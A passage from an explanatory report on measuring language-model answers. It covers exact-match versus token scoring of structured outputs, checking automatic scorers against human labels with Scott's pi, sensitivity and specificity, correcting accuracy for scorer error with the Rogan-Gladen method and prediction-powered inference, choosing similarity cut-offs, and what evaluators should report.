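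Exact match probably lowers the 48.6% further. The schema for the question about Hal Ashby's nationality requires a string called "reasoning", and a model could easily give a good explanation in different words. That one difference would make the whole object count as wrong.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of document. The best models got 83.0% of values right on text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best on the transcripts, had a token F1 of 46.4% there, almost twice its exact-match score. On text, its token F1 was 87.4% and its exact-match score was 82.2%. Different wording may therefore explain part of the drop on transcripts. Newer models have appeared since this test.

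*SO-Bench*, which tested models from 2025, found an even larger gap between fields and whole objects. With fuzzy matching, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73.1% of the fields right but only 18.9% of the complete objects. Field accuracy is more useful if a person will check and correct each record, while the share of completely correct objects matters more if a program will act on the whole record unchecked.

Singh and colleagues also combine seven metrics into an overall score, four of which measure only format or structure. GPT-5.4 came first overall with 87.0%, ahead of GLM-4.7 with 86.1%. But GLM-4.7 got slightly more values right (80.4% against 79.8%) and produced more completely correct objects (50.8% against 46.9%). GPT-5.4 came first because it followed the schema more often, which is counted several times in the overall score.

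## Checking a scorer against human judgement

Every automatic scorer makes mistakes, and an evaluator can count them by having people mark some of the same answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends doing this with a representative sample of answers.

### Sampling and labelling the answers

The sample should cover every model and every field, with answers picked at random within each model. The people judging should see the original reply as well as the extracted values, because otherwise they can't notice when an extractor has turned 40% into 4.0.

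A sample of difficult answers is good for finding a scorer's failures. For Norvane, an evaluator could change "raised" to "lowered" in correct answers and check whether the scorer detects the change. But error rates from such a sample don't apply to ordinary answers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested a scorer that flags unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 responses balanced across models and prompts, but on only 80% of 550 responses that included many hard cases.

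Checking a scorer on a strong model's answers requires a larger sample because few of the answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, 200 random answers contain about 20 wrong ones. A scorer could reject all 20 and still have a false-accept rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

The people who label the answers need written rules, and they shouldn't see the scorer's result or the name of the model. At least two of them should label some of the same answers independently. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), three people marked 1,200 answers to trivia questions, and each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average. The researchers then used one person per answer for the rest. If people disagree much more often than that, the evaluator should clarify the rules before concluding that the scorer is at fault. Specialized subjects need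 expert graders, and Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to check their automatic graders against domain experts before using them.

### Why high agreement can hide errors

Suppose people and a scorer mark the same 100 answers:

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| People say wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers, which looks good. But the scorer accepted six of the ten wrong answers, and a program that accepted everything would have reached 90% agreement. *Scott's pi* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

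pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from the average share of answers that people and the scorer accept, here (0.90 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.92. Two raters who each accepted 92% of answers at random would both accept 0.92² of them and both reject 0.08², so they would agree on 0.853. The observed agreement is also 0.92, so pi is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46. For the program that accepts everything, pi is −0.05.

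Pi doesn't show which kind of error the scorer makes, and it depends on the mix of answers. If half the answers were wrong and the scorer made each kind of error at the same rate as before, pi would fall to 0.32. Evaluators should therefore also report two rates:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, here 88/90, or 98%.
- *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 4/10, or 40%.

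Raw agreement can also favor the wrong scorer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges that looked for policy violations, which made up 8.3% of the sample. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% of the violations and cleared 92% of the other responses. Because most responses had no violations, judge B had higher raw agreement (90% against 85%), even though judge A had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

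A high correlation between a scorer's results and people's can be just as misleading. A scorer that gives every model exactly ten points less than people do still correlates perfectly with human scores. Thakur and colleagues found that substring matching ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although its pi was only 0.64. The models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps between them were large, and models closer in ability would have been a harder test.

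According to the same paper, judges that agree with people over 90% of the time can assign scores more than ten points away from people's. This can happen for one model when the agreement is an average over several models. It can't happen when the agreement and the scores come from the same set of answers, because each disagreement changes the score by at most one answer. This is a good reason to calculate agreement separately for each model.

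Rare errors are especially easy to miss. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checks for mistakes by AI agents handling transactions and detects only about a fifth of the kinds of mistake. The true error rate could be high even when such a judge flags almost no errors.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

A scorer accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

measured accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

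Solving this for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. If the measured accuracy is 62%, the sensitivity 80% and the specificity 98%, the true accuracy is (0.62 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.78, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 769 would then be correct. The scorer would accept 80% of those (615) and 2% of the 231 wrong ones (5), for a total of 620, which matches the measured 62%.

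The correction estimates how many answers are correct, but not which ones. It also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The evaluator knows the two rates only from a limited number of labelled answers, and this makes the corrected score less certain. Let *p* be the measured accuracy on *n* answers, *t* the corrected accuracy, *s* the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ correct answers, and *c* the specificity estimated from *m*₀ wrong ones. The standard error is approximately

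√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. In the example, suppose the scorer marks 1,000 answers and people label a separate random sample of 200, of which 154 are correct and 46 wrong. The interval is then 77% ± 7.4 points. Scoring more answers automatically barely helps. Even with an unlimited number, the interval would be ± 6.3 points, because the sensitivity still comes from only 154 answers.

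The 200 human labels alone give a better estimate than the correction does. If people judge 154 of 200 random answers correct, the estimated accuracy is 77% ± 5.8 points, without any automatic scorer. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the two error rates, not to measure the model's accuracy directly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the labels more directly. The basic version calculates how far the scorer's accuracy figure is from people's on the labelled sample and subtracts that difference from the score on the other answers. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human result:

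estimate = human accuracy on the labelled sample + *w* × (measured accuracy on the other answers − measured accuracy on the labelled sample)

The weight *w* is larger when the scorer's verdicts follow people's more closely. The formulas in the paper give these results for the example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 62% | ± 3.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 77% | ± 5.8 points |
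| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 77% | ± 7.4 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 77% | ± 5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 77% | ± 4.6 points |

The uncorrected score is 15 points too low, yet it has the narrowest interval. That interval reflects only the number of answers and doesn't account for the scorer's errors.

A big advantage of the older correction is that an evaluator can reuse the error rates on a test where models do better or worse. Lee and colleagues simulated this by keeping the true accuracy on the new test at 50% and varying the accuracy in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. The correction remained unbiased, but basic prediction-powered inference became biased.

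This correction works only if the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated both rates for GPT-5.4 from 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews, then used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Its intervals account for the uncertainty in both rates, but the paper lists the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

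### When error rates differ between models

That assumption often fails when an evaluator compares models. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B but words its answers in ways that the scorer often rejects. The scorer's specificity is 98% for both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Sensitivity of the scorer | 75% | 95% |
| Measured accuracy | 60.4% | 67.1% |
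| After one correction for both, with sensitivity 85% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| After a separate correction for each | 80% | 70% |

The scorer puts model B ahead by 6.7 points, and the shared correction increases this false lead to 8.1 points. A shared correction cannot fix a reversed ranking, because it divides the gap between the models by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This divisor is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect scorer that is better than chance, so the gap grows and the same model stays ahead.

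Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
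|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ got the direction right, and it still exaggerated the lead. The judge's task was much harder than matching an answer to a reference, because the judge was given the model's reasoning without its final answer or a reference. The judge also had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate, while the "true" accuracy depended only on the letter the model chose. Some of Gemma's apparent false rejects may therefore have been right answers with bad reasoning, which the judge was told to reject.

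A test that finds no significant difference between a judge's error rates on two models isn't enough to justify correcting both models' scores with the same rates. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in overall judge quality between the two models, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

A scorer's error rate can also change with the prompt. In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable responses under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another, although such small counts leave the true difference uncertain. In a separate comparison of 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher under a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than under a neutral prompt. When two language models rated the same responses, the increase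 was 2.3 points by either model's ratings. No person checked these labels, so the true effect could differ from both figures.

If the main aim is to compare two models or prompts, human labels are most useful when they cover both sides' answers to the same questions.

### Choosing a similarity cut-off

An evaluator who uses BERTScore or another similarity score also needs labelled answers to set the cut-off. The evaluator splits them into two groups, keeping all the answers to a question in the same group, and tries several cut-offs on one of them. With invented results:

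| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 96% | 40% | 0.36 |
| 0.85 | 88% | 65% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 85% | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 35% | 96% | 0.31 |

Collot and colleagues recommend the cut-off with the highest *Youden's J*, shown in the last column. If the scorer's error rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between them equals J times the true gap. At a cut-off of 0.90, a true gap of ten points would be measured as 5.5. An evaluator who considers false accepts worse than false rejects, for example when using the score as a training reward, might choose 0.95 instead.

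The evaluator then fixes the cut-off and measures both error rates on the other group. These rates are usually a little worse, because the cut-off partly fits chance features of the answers used to choose it. If J drops from 0.55 to 0.47, the evaluator should report 0.47 and not try another cut-off on the same test group. When the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap heavily, even the best cut-off will have a low J, and the field needs a different scorer.

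Crayton treats any change to the prompt, labelling scheme, judge or mix of models as a reason to validate again. A cut-off chosen for the "reason" field may also fail on another field with longer answers. If only the encoder or matcher changes, the evaluator can rerun it on answers that people have already labelled. But a new model under test produces new answers, and people have to label some of those.

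### What to report

Someone reading a benchmark result should be able to work out how a reply became a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to name the model that graded the answers, describe any changes to it, and state whether they checked it against people or another grader and how well the two agreed. Structured answers need more detail:

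| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Schema | The full schema, the prompt, and whether the decoder enforced the format |
| Extraction | The patterns in order, or the extractor's model version and prompt |
| Normalization | Every rule, including those for dates, units and missing values |
| Comparison | The rule and weight for each field, with software versions, the encoder and layer, or the matcher's version and prompt |
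| Cut-offs and tolerances | Their values and the data used to choose them |
| Unparsed answers | The number for each model and how they affected the score |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity for each model and field, with the number of labels |
| Corrections | The scores before and after, and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers |

Unparsed answers need separate figures for each model because the numbers can differ widely, as they did in the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

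The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine their methods between runs to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Publishing the raw replies with the verdict on each field is even more useful where privacy and security allow, because other researchers can then rescore the answers with a different method.
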